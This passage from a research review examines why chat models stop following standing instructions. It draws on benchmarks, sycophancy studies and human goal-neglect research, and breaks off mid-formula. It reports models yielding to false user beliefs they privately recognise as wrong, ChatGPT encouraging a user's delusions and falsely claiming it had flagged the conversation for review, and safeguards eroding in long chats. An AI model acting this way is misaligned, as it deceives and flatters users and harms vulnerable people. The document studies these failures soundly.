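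The design also needs conversations in which the developer explicitly withdraws the limit, after both short and long histories. A model that ignored every request for a longer answer would score 100% in all four cells of the table, but it would be useless to a developer who wanted to change the rule. Conversations with a withdrawn limit show whether a model with high adherence is following the developer's current instructions or would keep its answers short regardless.

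### Which failure existing studies show

SEQUOR, the benchmark of 50-round conversations, provides evidence of spontaneous drift. Its simulated users asked unrelated everyday questions and never pressured the models to break the rule, and the models followed a replacement rule when the user gave one. Li and colleagues' control without a partner prompt supports a similar conclusion for much older models.

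Other studies combine longer conversations with user pressure. *Drift No More?* adds conflicting requests to its rewriting task and makes them stronger each round. Zhu and Yuan tested updates and revocations separately, but the messages that lengthen their main conversations also push the model toward breaking its instructions. For example, one rule requires exactly three bullet points, and the user then asks the model to "explain the pros and cons of each approach". This pressure is mild at first but grows as the conversation goes on.

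Kruthof's experiment with research proposals comes close to the crossed design. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence averaged 3.77 in a single turn, 3.66 after six turns in which the user only wrote "Continue.", and 3.45 after six turns of pressure such as "Add one more component". These averages suggest that a longer conversation lowers adherence slightly and that pressure has a larger effect.

The small effect of conversation length, a drop from 3.77 to 3.66, may come entirely from the scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all the single-turn and pressure runs in these averages, but GPT-5.4 judged the neutral runs of one of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored that model 0.81 points lower than Opus did on the same runs. Averaged over seven models, that difference lowers the neutral score by about 0.12, slightly more than the whole drop. When the same arrangement of judges scored both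 six-turn conditions, pressure lowered adherence by about 0.33 points. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that models yield to pressure, but almost none that they drift spontaneously within six turns.

Kruthof did not separately test a single push with a short history, but the scores for each turn give partial evidence of its effect. Under pressure, the share of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's proposals that broke or stretched a constraint rose from 42% at turn 1 to 79% at turn 2, right after the first push, and reached 87% by turn 5. GPT-5.4's adherence hardly changed. Kruthof acknowledges that "Continue." is not perfectly neutral, because it invites the model to elaborate.

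#### Conflicts with the system prompt

*IHDec* tests the two factors in combination, though its longer conversations are still short. It uses IHEval, a benchmark in which the system prompt sets formatting rules. In one example, the system prompt requires two labelled paragraphs in capital letters, and the user asks for one paragraph in lower case. The table shows the percentage of rules followed. ISE is a training method that marks each token with the role it came from, so that the model can give the system prompt priority.

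| Model | No conflict, one turn | No conflict, several turns | Conflict, one turn | Conflict, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 31.2 |
| Llama with ISE | 42.1 | 36.0 | 26.8 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.0 | 75.1 | 31.3 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8 | 85.6 | 27.7 | 25.8 |

Without a conflict, extra turns made little difference except to the model with ISE. A conflict in a single turn lowered the three ordinary models' scores by 40 to 57 points. Extra turns made conflicts harder for the ISE model and Qwen3 4B but easier for ordinary Llama. Some of the longer conversations contain a conflict only in an earlier message, which may make them easier.

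Liu and colleagues then edited the ISE model's earlier replies to find the cause of its decline. In one version, they replaced each reply with the same neutral text, "I understand. Let me help you with your request." In another, they used GPT-4o's replies to the same requests with the conflicting demands removed, so none of the replies obeyed the user over the system prompt. The model followed the system prompt more often with the neutral text than with its original replies, and most often with GPT-4o's replies.

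The neutral sentence also shortened the conversation, which might have helped. But GPT-4o's replies were full answers and helped more, so the content of the replies must matter. When a user contradicts the system prompt twice, some of the damage apparently comes from the model's own first concession, which then serves as an example. This fits the effect of earlier replies that Robinette and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that the same thing causes spontaneous drift, because the user in these conversations had asked for the breach.

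### Sycophancy over several turns

The largest body of work on yielding to user pressure concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of the truth. These studies usually test whether a model keeps a correct answer rather than whether it follows a rule. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON Bench, with 500 prompts and five turns of scripted persuasion. It records the turn at which the model first reverses its position and the number of reversals.

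*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the conversations to as many as 25 turns. A language model played a confidently wrong user, writing each objection in response to the previous reply. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained correctly that the sensors detect metal, but gave in at turn 12, even though it described agreeing as a lie in its written reasoning at that point.

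A model collapsed when it asserted the user's false belief as a general truth. Its reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–89% of the collapses that the researchers could check, depending on the model and the type of question. The table shows the percentage of conversations about false beliefs that had collapsed by each turn.

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
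|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 |

These totals can only rise, because each conversation ends at the first collapse, so the collapse rate among the remaining conversations is more informative. GPT-5.6 Terra still held its position in 75 conversations after turn 5, and it gave in by turn 10 in 20 of them (27%). Of the 42 conversations in which it still held its position at turn 20, it gave in by turn 25 in seven (17%). The model did not become easier to sway on average, though the remaining conversations probably involved the beliefs it held most firmly.

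*SPINE* has no neutral condition, so it can't show that length itself weakened the models, but it does show that the kind of pressure matters when length is constant. By turn 5, DeepSeek had collapsed in 50% of conversations with the adaptive user and 20% of those with SYCON Bench's fixed scripts. Emotional appeals were followed by a weaker position 44% of the time, compared with 22% for plain disagreement.

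#### Giving in and accepting a correction

A model should resist unjustified pressure from a user but still change its answer when given a good reason. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) criticises SYCON Bench for not separating unjustified yielding from a justified change of mind. Its own benchmark scores the two separately in conversations with five user messages. Eight current models gave sycophantic replies in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the conversations designed to provoke them. None of them broke the benchmark's rule that a model should revise its position when the user supplies good evidence.

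Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of the failures their judge cited came after the first reply, and they conclude that sycophancy builds over turns. But an even spread across the five replies would already put 80% of the failures after the first. The first reply also comes before the user has pushed back, so the remaining difference is hard to attribute to conversation length.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by having a simulated user disagree with their answers, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. In a neutral control, the user only asked the model to double-check. Llama 3.3 70B changed a correct answer in 4% of the control conversations and in 96–100% of those with pressure, so pressure clearly caused the change.

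To measure whether models could tell good corrections from bad ones, the researchers used a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of right corrections that the model accepts, F is the share of wrong ones it accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that accepts 80% of right corrections and 20% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.7. A model that accepts 90% of right corrections and 70% of wrong ones has a d′ of only about 0.8, although it accepts more of the right ones. Two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8 under pressure, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models stayed below 0.9.

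Instructing Llama to change an answer only for reasons that held up when re-examined made it much less likely to accept corrections. When the user claimed expertise, its acceptance of wrong corrections fell from 97% to 11%, but its acceptance of right ones also fell, from 99% to 38%. In a test of standing instructions, including explicit revocations would expose the same problem, in which a model resists legitimate changes along with unwarranted pressure.

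Repeated pushing added little in the study by Basta and colleagues. In 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and correctness, models were most likely to give in at the first push. *SPINE* found many later collapses, perhaps because its user made a new argument each time, while Basta and colleagues used short fixed statements without reasons.

#### From answers to rules

A second experiment by Basta and colleagues is closer to instruction drift because the model had a standing instruction. It acted as a customer-support agent and was allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Users without valid verification claimed authority, cited documents or repeated the request. Five of the seven models never broke the rule in 960 such conversations each. These five also made the change for at least 98% of verified users, so they were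 not refusing everyone.

Llama was one of the five, although it had abandoned almost every correct answer under pressure. Sycophancy about facts therefore doesn't predict whether a model will keep a developer's rule. The rule in this experiment was unusually clear because a system message stated whether the condition had been met. Users may find it easier to talk a model out of a rule like the tutor's, which requires judgement about what counts as giving the answer.

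Long histories may also make models more agreeable even without user pressure. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of context from 38 users and found that models usually became more agreeable when given it. The largest increases came with stored user profiles, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even with artificial context unrelated to the user. Such an effect could make user pressure more effective in longer contexts, but the study measured agreement in general, not adherence to standing instructions.

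### When the task arrives in pieces

Most of the results in Philippe Laban and colleagues' *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* concern tasks whose details arrive over several messages. This is a different problem from drift, though the paper is often cited as evidence of drift. The researchers split tasks that fit in one message into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. For example, a request for a program might begin with its general purpose, with the required inputs and the exceptions following in later messages.

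Laban and colleagues found that models averaged 90% when they received the whole task at once and 65% when they received it in pieces. In the second case, the models began to answer before they had the whole task, though nobody pressured them or withdrew an earlier requirement. Models that made a mistake early in the conversation did not recover.

The headline result is an average loss of 39%. The fall from 90% to 65% is a relative loss of only 28%, so the two figures presumably average the results differently. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an updated loss of 33% for newer models, some of which lost only 10–20% on Python programming. The simulated users never changed their minds, and Laban suspects that losses would be larger with real users who do.

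Neither figure measures a fall in adherence to a standing instruction. To measure that, the user would have to state the full rule at the start and add nothing to it, as in SEQUOR. For a task that arrived in pieces, the researchers recommend asking the model to summarise all the requests and starting a new chat with the summary, because this puts the complete task in one place. That reason doesn't apply to a rule in the system prompt, which is already complete.

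### Two cases from real use

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

This admission is important because OpenAI can see how its models behave in use, but it doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. OpenAI gave no failure rates for short and long conversations and did not say whether the users had pressed for the harmful answer. The safeguards it describes also come from training, so their weakening is more like a change in the default assistant character than drift from an instruction in the context.

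Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. In one such test, users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. That test combines length with user pressure, so the result is reassuring about a dangerous combination but can't show how much each contributes.

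The other case involves a single user, Allan Brooks. In May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. According to Fortune (2025), the exchange ran to more than a million words over 300 hours, and Brooks had no history of mental illness. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission.

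*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT responded when Brooks finally asked it to report their conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT said it was escalating the matter for review, and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags". When Brooks questioned this, ChatGPT insisted it was true, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability. Yielding to a user's disagreement can't explain ChatGPT's insistence, although it may still have been telling Brooks what it thought he wanted to hear.

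The earlier encouragement looks more like sycophancy, but we can't separate sycophancy from the effects of length using the transcripts. There is no matching short conversation to compare, and both Brooks's messages and ChatGPT's own replies shaped what came next. Some of the early text may also have dropped out of the context window, since a million words is about 1.3 million tokens, too much even for the largest Claude window.

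Another chatbot, Google Gemini, helped Brooks break free. Asking a chatbot that lacks the long conversation history is roughly like running the short condition in a crossed design. But Gemini is also a different model, so its answer doesn't show what ChatGPT would have written in a new chat.

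## Forgetting an instruction and neglecting a remembered one

A model can stop following an instruction even when nobody has pressured it to or changed the instruction. It may have lost the instruction, or it may still have it and not act on it. Storing the conversation better would help only if the instruction was lost.

Psychologists first distinguished forgetting an instruction from neglecting a remembered one in patients with frontal lobe damage. Duncan and Baddeley describe two examples in *The central executive component of working memory*, a research report from around 1991. When the neurologist Luria asked patients to raise a hand when a light came on, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" without moving. Another patient was given scissors and string and told not to cut yet, but started cutting and said "Yes, I know I'm not to cut it" while continuing to cut.

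In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996) defined *goal neglect* as "disregard of a task requirement even though it has been understood" and remembered. They found it in some healthy people as well as in patients with frontal lobe damage.

### The letter-monitoring task

Luria's examples were occasional and unpredictable, so Duncan's group needed a task that would produce neglect more often. In the letter-monitoring task, each trial lasts a few seconds and goes as follows:

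1. The words "WATCH LEFT" or "WATCH RIGHT" appear on a screen.
2. Ten pairs of letters or digits flash up side by side, one pair every 0.4 seconds. The person reads aloud the letters on the side they are watching and ignores the digits.
3. A plus or minus sign appears briefly in the centre. A plus means "watch the right side from now on" and a minus means "watch the left side".
4. Three more pairs appear, and the last two are letters.

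The sign tells the person to stay on the same side on half of the trials and to switch on the other half. Arabacı, Cakir and Parris (2024), in *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities*, point out that someone who ignores the sign will still be right on the stay trials, so only the switch trials reveal neglect. Li and colleagues used the same logic when they asked a question about London to test the rule about mentioning Tokyo.

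Duncan and Baddeley report results for 90 adults aged 29 to 47. A person passed a group of four trials by getting at least one switch trial and one stay trial right. In the first 12 trials, 73 people passed at least two of the three groups and 15 passed none. Fourteen of those 15 kept watching the side they had started on.

All 15 could state the rule. Before the test, the experimenters asked everyone what the two signs meant, and repeated the rule and the practice until the answer was right. They asked again after the 12 trials, and everyone answered correctly. They had also left a sheet marked "PLUS" on the right of the table and one marked "MINUS" on the left.

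Five of seven patients with head injuries largely confined to the frontal lobes also failed all three groups. Healthy people were more likely to show neglect if they scored low on a test of reasoning with shapes. Those who scored more than one standard deviation below the population average were almost certain to fail, and nobody who scored more than one standard deviation above it failed, though few of the 90 were at either extreme.

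Arabacı and colleagues tested whether brain stimulation changes neglect by giving 26 young adults 20 minutes of magnetic stimulation over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and, on another day, a sham version. They report less neglect after the real stimulation, mainly in people with high reasoning scores. But scores on the switch trials averaged 0.88 out of 1 after stimulation and 0.87 after the sham, so the effect depends on a statistical adjustment for age and reasoning scores. The frontal patients are better evidence, although there were only seven.

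#### Neglect from the start

The people who neglected the sign did so from the beginning. Sixty of the 90 passed the first group of four trials. Of the 30 who failed it, 14 passed the second group, and only one of the remaining 16 passed the third. People who passed a group very rarely failed a later one.

Prompting helped people follow the rule. Before the next 12 trials, the experimenters asked everyone to repeat it. After each of those trials, they also asked half of the participants which sign had appeared and which side they had watched. Seven of the 15 people who had failed then began to follow the sign and did so for the rest of the session. In a separate group of 41 people aged 60 to 70, the experimenters eventually pointed out each mistake, and by the last four trials everyone had managed to follow the rule. These people could evidently switch sides in time, but hearing the instruction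 once had not been enough to make them do it.

### Instructions that never apply

Experiments that Duncan and colleagues published in 2008 suggest that neglect depends more on how much a person was told beforehand than on how much they have to do at the moment of responding.

Bhandari and Duncan (2014) describe one of these experiments in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*. People saw two digits, each inside a coloured shape. If the shapes matched in colour or in form, but not both, they had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise, they had to do nothing.

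One group learned only these rules, while the other also learned and practised adding up any digits that appeared without shapes. The experimenters then told the second group that no such digits would appear in the main part of the experiment, so both groups did the same task. Yet those who had learned the extra rule were much more likely to neglect one of the others. A common error was to press the key when the shapes matched in both colour and form.

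The 2008 study proposed that people assemble their instructions into a "task model" with limited capacity, in which the rules compete and some become too weak to guide behaviour. Duncan and Baddeley had already seen a hint of this when they added a second task to letter monitoring, which was to press a key when a dot appeared. People who heard about the dots after the letter task missed an average of 6.6 of the first 12, compared with 3.2 for people who heard about them first. Everyone could state the rule about the dots. The order of the instructions did not affect neglect of the plus and minus signs.

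Bhandari and Duncan later revised the 2008 account. They gave 32 adults tasks with two parts, such as one about vehicles and one about books. In the vehicle part, people had to touch a lower-case letter unless there was a dot beneath it, in which case they touched the dot. In a more complex version, they first had to apply two other rules to choose one of four pictures. Adding rules to the vehicle part made people worse at following the exception about the dot, but adding rules to the book part had no detectable effect on it. This suggests that how well people follow a rule depends on the complexity of the part of the task it belongs to, not on the total number of rules.

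How demanding each trial was again made little difference. Some trials in the complex version showed only one picture, so people had no choice to make. They followed the exception on 84.0% of these trials and 81.4% of the full trials, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had up to 20 seconds to respond, so neglect does not require time pressure.

These more complicated tasks also show that neglect and forgetting are hard to distinguish. Bhandari and Duncan found 30 cases in which someone got an exception wrong at least half the time. In nine of them, the person later misstated the rule in a way that explained the errors. In a second experiment, forgetting explained 23 of 48 such cases. Many of the other errors were confusions between two signs or two responses. People ignored the exception altogether in only 11 of the 30 cases and six of the 48.

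### When the goal is rarely needed

Kane and Engle (2003) studied another kind of neglect in healthy people, using the Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a printed colour word. If the word "red" is in red ink, reading the word gives the right answer, so a person can neglect the goal without making a mistake. Kane and Engle varied how often the word and the ink colour matched. When they matched on most trials, people made more errors on the rare trials where they conflicted, especially people with low working memory capacity. When conflicts were frequent, each one reminded people to name the ink colour, and those with low capacity no longer made noticeably more errors than the others.

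The usual explanation is that a habit takes over when the goal is not active enough to prevent it. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* (Friedman and Robbins, 2022) discusses this as a general account of why some people do worse than others on tasks that require holding back a response.

Bhandari and Duncan caution that it is unclear how closely the various errors called "goal neglect" are related. In the Stroop task, people who mostly follow the goal seem to lose it on some trials. In letter monitoring, some people never acted on the sign until someone prompted them.

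Kane and Engle's result suggests an experiment with chat models. Suppose an algebra tutor is told not to solve students' equations. In one conversation, the student asks 29 questions about what terms mean, and any ordinary reply would follow the rule. In another, the student asks for solutions 29 times, and the tutor correctly gives only hints. If models behaved like people in the Stroop task, the tutor in the first conversation would be more likely to solve the equation when asked in round 30. The drift studies described so far did not vary how often earlier requests tested a rule.

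### StateTrack-Bench

Zhu and Yuan designed the benchmark StateTrack-Bench to separate lost instructions from neglected ones in chat models. In each conversation, the user states one rule and then asks related questions that do not repeat it. The rules concern numbers, format, a persona, a remembered fact or a condition. In one failure, GPT-5.4 was told "Never recommend any product priced above $50" and recommended headphones costing $349.

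Zhu and Yuan tested seven models at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, with 125 tests per model. To check recall, they forked the conversation into two copies. In one, the model answered the next question, and a judge model decided whether the reply was satisfactory. In the other, they asked the model to list all the instructions in force.

Each test gives two results. Let b = 1 if the model's reply complies and 0 if it does not, and let r = 1 if the model restates the rule correctly and 0 if it does not. Over N tests, the two kinds of mismatch are:

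SIC⁺ = (1/N) Σ 1[r = 1 and b = 0]

SIC⁻ = (1/N) Σ 1[r = 0 and b = 1]

1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Zhu and Yuan call a gap between recall and compliance "state integrity collapse" (SIC). SIC⁺ is the share of tests in which the model could state the rule but did not follow it, and SIC⁻ is the share in which it followed the rule but could not state it.

Counting mismatches test by test matters because averages can hide them. Suppose a model restates the rule in nine of ten tests and follows it in nine. The averages are equal, but if the two failures occurred in different tests, SIC⁺ and SIC⁻ are both 10%.

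SIC⁺ does not measure a change over time, although Zhu and Yuan call it "behavioral drift". A model that broke a rule at every turn while restating it perfectly would have an SIC⁺ of 100% and no instruction drift.

The table shows the percentage of satisfactory replies at the first and last test points, and the number of failures in which the model still restated the rule.

| Model | Turn 3 | Turn 12 | Failures in 125 tests | Rule restated correctly |
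|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100 | 100 | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92 | 96 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 92 | 96 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 96 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 88 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64 | 54 | 47 | 43 |

The 88.6% reported earlier is 70 of these 79 failures (95% confidence interval: 79.7% to 93.9%). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the one weak model, accounts for 47 of the failures. The other models restated the rule in 27 of their 32 failures. As a share of all 875 tests, SIC⁺ was 8.0%.

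#### Little drift within twelve turns

The average score was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, and stayed between 90% and 92% throughout. Without Gemini, it rose slightly, from 95.3% to 96.0%. Gemini's ten-point drop amounts to two or three conversations if there were 25 at each turn, though 54% of 25 is not a whole number. The core benchmark therefore provides evidence about why models break rules, but little about drift.

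Compliance fell more in one test of longer conversations than in another. In the first, a set of 40 conversations, GPT-5.4 fell from 92.5% at turn 20 to 82.5% at turn 50, and Gemini fell from 47.5% to 32.5%. In the second, six models other than Gemini followed rules about numbers, format and conditions in 68 of 72 cases at turn 12, 69 at turn 30 and 65 at turn 50. In all seven failures at turn 50, the model restated the rule correctly.

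Five of those seven failures involved counting something in the model's own reply. A model told to end each reply with its exact word count may try to comply but miscount. That would be a failure of ability rather than neglect, and the model could recall the instruction correctly in either case, so correct recall doesn't show which one occurred.

#### What counted as a failure

The 88.6% figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because a reply counted as a failure if it broke the rule or did not properly answer the user's latest question. When Zhu and Yuan scored these two criteria separately in 70 additional replies, 30 failed by the combined standard but only 13 broke the rule. Some of the original 79 failures may therefore be poor answers that followed the rule, and correct recall of the rule would be unsurprising in those cases.

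The recall results from the same 70 replies were very different. The models could restate the rule in only three of the 13 cases where they broke it. In ten other cases, they followed the rule but did not restate it. Almost all of the failed restatements came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which restated the rule in one test out of ten, and Gemini, which never did. In the main test, however, both had restated the rule in most of the cases where they broke it. In at least one case, Claude refused to reveal its instructions, which counted as failed recall. The result evidently depends a good deal on how the model responds to being asked for the rule.

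In the main test, Zhu and Yuan checked recall only after failures, so the results can't show whether models that broke a rule were less able to state it than models that kept it. Kruthof's experiment avoids this problem by asking for the constraints in every run, and nearly all the restatements were accurate. Together, the two studies make it likely that models can still recall the rule in most lapses, but not that they can in close to nine in ten.

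#### When the user changes the rule

In a separate test, the user changed or withdrew the rule before the last question. Only one of 35 replies followed the old rule. Zhu and Yuan then had software insert a list of current rules into the conversation, but deliberately left the old rule on the list. Of the 35 replies, 26 then followed the old rule, even though the user's message changing it was still in the conversation. When the list was correct, no replies followed the old rule.

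These models readily accepted a change, whereas people who neglect a rule often fail to switch. Fourteen of the 15 adults who neglected the sign in letter monitoring stayed on their original side. Bhandari and Duncan also mention young children who keep sorting cards by the old feature even though they know the new rule is to sort by another. The comparison is not exact, because the user stated the change plainly in a recent message, while the plus and minus signs had meaning only through a rule that people had learned earlier.

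### How far the likeness to goal neglect holds

A model that restates a rule and then breaks it looks much like Luria's patient. Whether "goal neglect" is the right name for this behavior depends on several conditions that researchers checked in the experiments with people.

Correct recall on request does not show that a rule was active when the lapse occurred, in either models or people. A model can reread the requirement when asked, whereas a person must have remembered it. But the sheets marked "PLUS" and "MINUS" stayed on the table, and a question about the rules can remind people of a rule that nothing in the task itself brought to mind. Bhandari and Duncan suggest that this prompting may be why people recall neglected rules at the end of an experiment.

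The person must also be able to do what the rule requires. Duncan and Baddeley confirmed this by correcting people until they succeeded. Zhu and Yuan's closest equivalent was to restate the rule after a model failed. Based on their percentages, the models then recovered fully in 49 of the 79 cases and at least partly in 67. In the other 12, the reminder had no effect, and the model may have been unable to comply.

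People neglect a rule more often when they have learned others along with it. Models also follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number grows, but the experiments showing this generally added rules that the model had to obey at the same time. When Zhu and Yuan gave models two rules at once, 76.5% of replies satisfied both, which they take as a sign that the rules interfere with each other. But the models followed each rule in 82.4% of replies, about the same as the 81.4% for single rules in the 70 additional replies. The 76.5% may be lower only because a reply had to satisfy both rules to count. A test closer to the 2008 experiment would add instructions to the system prompt for a kind of request that never comes, and measure whether the model follows the remaining rules less often.

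Human neglect and instruction drift differ most in their timing. In letter monitoring, neglect was present from the first trials, became less common as people settled into the task, and lessened further with prompting. Bhandari and Duncan likewise found that it develops and stabilises over the first few trials. Instruction drift requires the model to follow the rule at first and then do so less often. The failures in StateTrack-Bench were about as common at turn 3 as at turn 12, so they are not drift, and their timing is closer to that of human neglect. The decline over 50 rounds in SEQUOR is drift, and Duncan's experiments showed no similar decline.

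"Goal neglect" can describe a single lapse in which a model had the rule and could have followed it but did not. It is a poor name for drift because it suggests that people show the same decline, whereas people in the experiments that defined the term mostly improved.

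## Decay and interference as causes of forgetting

A chat model that breaks a rule late in a conversation can usually still restate it, so the rule's influence on the reply has weakened even though the model can still access its words. Psychologists have long debated two main explanations for why memories weaken, and both could apply to a rule in a context window. In *decay*, a memory weakens through the passage of time alone. In *interference*, a person fails to retrieve or use a memory because other material competes with it.

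Interference is *retroactive* when new material disrupts an older memory, as when a new phone number makes the old one hard to recall. It is *proactive* when an older memory disrupts a newer one, as when the old number keeps coming to mind in place of the new one. The algebra tutor receives its rule before the 29 rounds of algebra, so any interference with the rule would be retroactive.

### The debate about human memory

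People forget even three letters within about 20 seconds if they cannot repeat them to themselves. The classic experiments prevented this rehearsal by having people count backwards during the delay. The forgetting could therefore come from the passage of time (decay) or from the counting (interference). These causes are hard to separate because a longer delay contains more counting, while an empty delay lets people rehearse. Norris, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of processing load on loss of information from short-term memory*, trace this problem to the psychologist McGeoch, who pointed out that nobody can lengthen a delay without also changing what happens in it.

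The leading decay theory is *time-based resource sharing*, which Barrouillet and colleagues developed. According to this theory, attention can serve only one purpose at a time. A person refreshes a memory by attending to it, and memories decay while the person attends to something else. Recall therefore depends on the share of time that another task takes up. *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* (Lemaire and Portrat, 2018) gives the example of someone who memorises the letters J, N, H and F while responding to a distraction every two seconds. If each response takes one second, half the time is left for refreshing. If each takes a second and a half, only a quarter is left, and the theory predicts worse recall, even though the delay and the number of distractions are the same.

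The best-known evidence for interference comes from Keppel and Underwood, who repeated the three-letter experiment in 1962 and analyzed each person's first trial separately. People forgot almost nothing on that trial, even after 18 seconds of counting backwards. The delay began to matter only on later trials, when people could confuse the new letters with earlier ones. If time alone erased the letters, people should have forgotten them on the first trial too.

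Lewandowsky and Oberauer argue that short-term memory does not decay. *Computational Constraints in Cognitive Theories of Forgetting* (Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2012) reviews tests of computer models of decay and interference. Two decay models predicted too large an effect of delay and too small an effect of distractions. A model called SOB, in which time plays no part, fitted the results well. A computer version of time-based resource sharing did better than the earlier decay models, but SOB fitted as well or better. Lewandowsky helped develop SOB, so these comparisons come from one side of the debate.

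Ecker and Lewandowsky also argue that decay theories stated only in words are too flexible. Such a theory can attribute any memory that survives to sufficient rehearsal and any that fades to insufficient rehearsal. They count at least 144 ways to turn one such theory into a working model, with widely different predictions.

#### Varying events while holding time constant

Norris and colleagues tried to separate the effect of time from the effect of intervening events. They read four consonants to 54 young people, who then named the ink colours of words on a screen before writing down the letters. For one group, the word and its ink colour conflicted, as in the difficult trials of the Stroop task. For the other two groups, the word and ink colour matched, but the words appeared faster for one group than for the other. The table shows the results after 12 seconds.

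| Task during the delay | Time per word | Words named | Letters recalled in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting colours | 0.75 s | 15 | 34% |
| Matching colours | 0.75 s | 15 | 55% |
| Matching colours | 0.5 s | 23 | 38% |

Conflicting colours did about as much damage as increasing the number of words named from 15 to 23. This result contradicts two predictions. If all three tasks prevented rehearsal and only time mattered, the groups should have done equally well. If only the number of events mattered, the two groups that named 15 words should have done equally well and the group that named 23 should have done worst.

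The results fit theories in which a demanding task leaves less attention for keeping the letters in memory. A defender of interference theories could reply that a conflicting word brings two colours to mind and so interferes more. Norris and colleagues object that these theories give no way to predict which features will compete, so the reply could explain almost any result.

Many psychologists now accept that both decay and interference may cause forgetting. In an older experiment by Waugh and Norman, people's memory for a digit depended on how many digits followed it, and the speed of presentation seemed not to matter. However, Lemaire and Portrat describe a reanalysis which found that people recalled the earlier digits better when the list was presented quickly. Lemaire and Portrat's model includes both decay and interference.

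### Altmann and Gray on forgetting the last task

Altmann and Gray proposed in 2002 that decay is useful because it keeps old instructions from interfering with new ones. They studied people who had to switch often between two simple tasks. *Temporal Distinctiveness in Task Switching* describes a typical version, in which a person sees a digit and judges either whether it is odd or even, or whether it is lower or higher than 5. The person cannot tell from the digit which judgement to make, so they have to remember the current instruction. If every past instruction stayed at full strength in memory, the newest would be hard to pick out. Altmann and Gray therefore suggested that each instruction begins to fade soon after the person takes it in, and is weak by the time the next one arrives.

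To test this, they gave people an instruction once, followed by a run of trials without a reminder, and repeated the procedure hundreds of times. Responses became gradually slower and less accurate during each run, although practice would normally make them faster. The decline was less steep when new instructions came less often, as the theory predicts, because there was less need for the old instruction to fade.

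Lemaire and Portrat set out a related model as two equations. The first makes a memory's activation A fall with the time t since the person encoded it. The second gives the probability of retrieving memory i when it competes with others:

A(t) = −0.5 ln t

P(i) = e^(A_i/s) / Σ_j e^(A_j/s)

Here s represents random noise. If s is 0.5, an instruction that is one second old has an 80% chance of beating one that is four seconds old. Nine seconds later, when the two are 10 and 13 seconds old, its chance is only 57%. The chance falls even though no new instruction has arrived, because both memories have faded and their strengths are now closer.

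This slowing is a closer human parallel to instruction drift than the goal neglect in Duncan's experiments, where people mostly improved. However, each trial adds an event as well as a second or two, so the slowing could have come from the trials themselves rather than the passage of time. Oberauer and colleagues propose another way that people could keep old instructions from interfering, which is to actively remove memories they no longer need. Removal would make switching easier, but it would not by itself explain why people slow down before any switch.

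The idea that interference speeds up fading may also apply only to short-term memory. Baumann, Crawshaw and McFadyen (2019), in *Survival of the Fittest*, showed people photographs of indoor scenes. A week later, recognition had fallen by 14 percentage points for scenes from categories shown once, but by only 5 points for scenes from categories with ten similar pictures. Other events during the week could also have interfered with memory, so this experiment cannot isolate decay either.

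### What decay could mean in a transformer

Decay in the strict sense cannot happen in an ordinary transformer, because no time passes for the model between messages. The nearest equivalent is an effect of distance, counted in tokens. Transformers need some way to represent word order, and many use *rotary position encoding*, which makes the attention score between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, analyse a one-layer transformer that has two pieces of text with the same content at different distances. Their result implies a score of the form

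s(D) = Σ_b w_b cos(Dθ_b + ψ_b)

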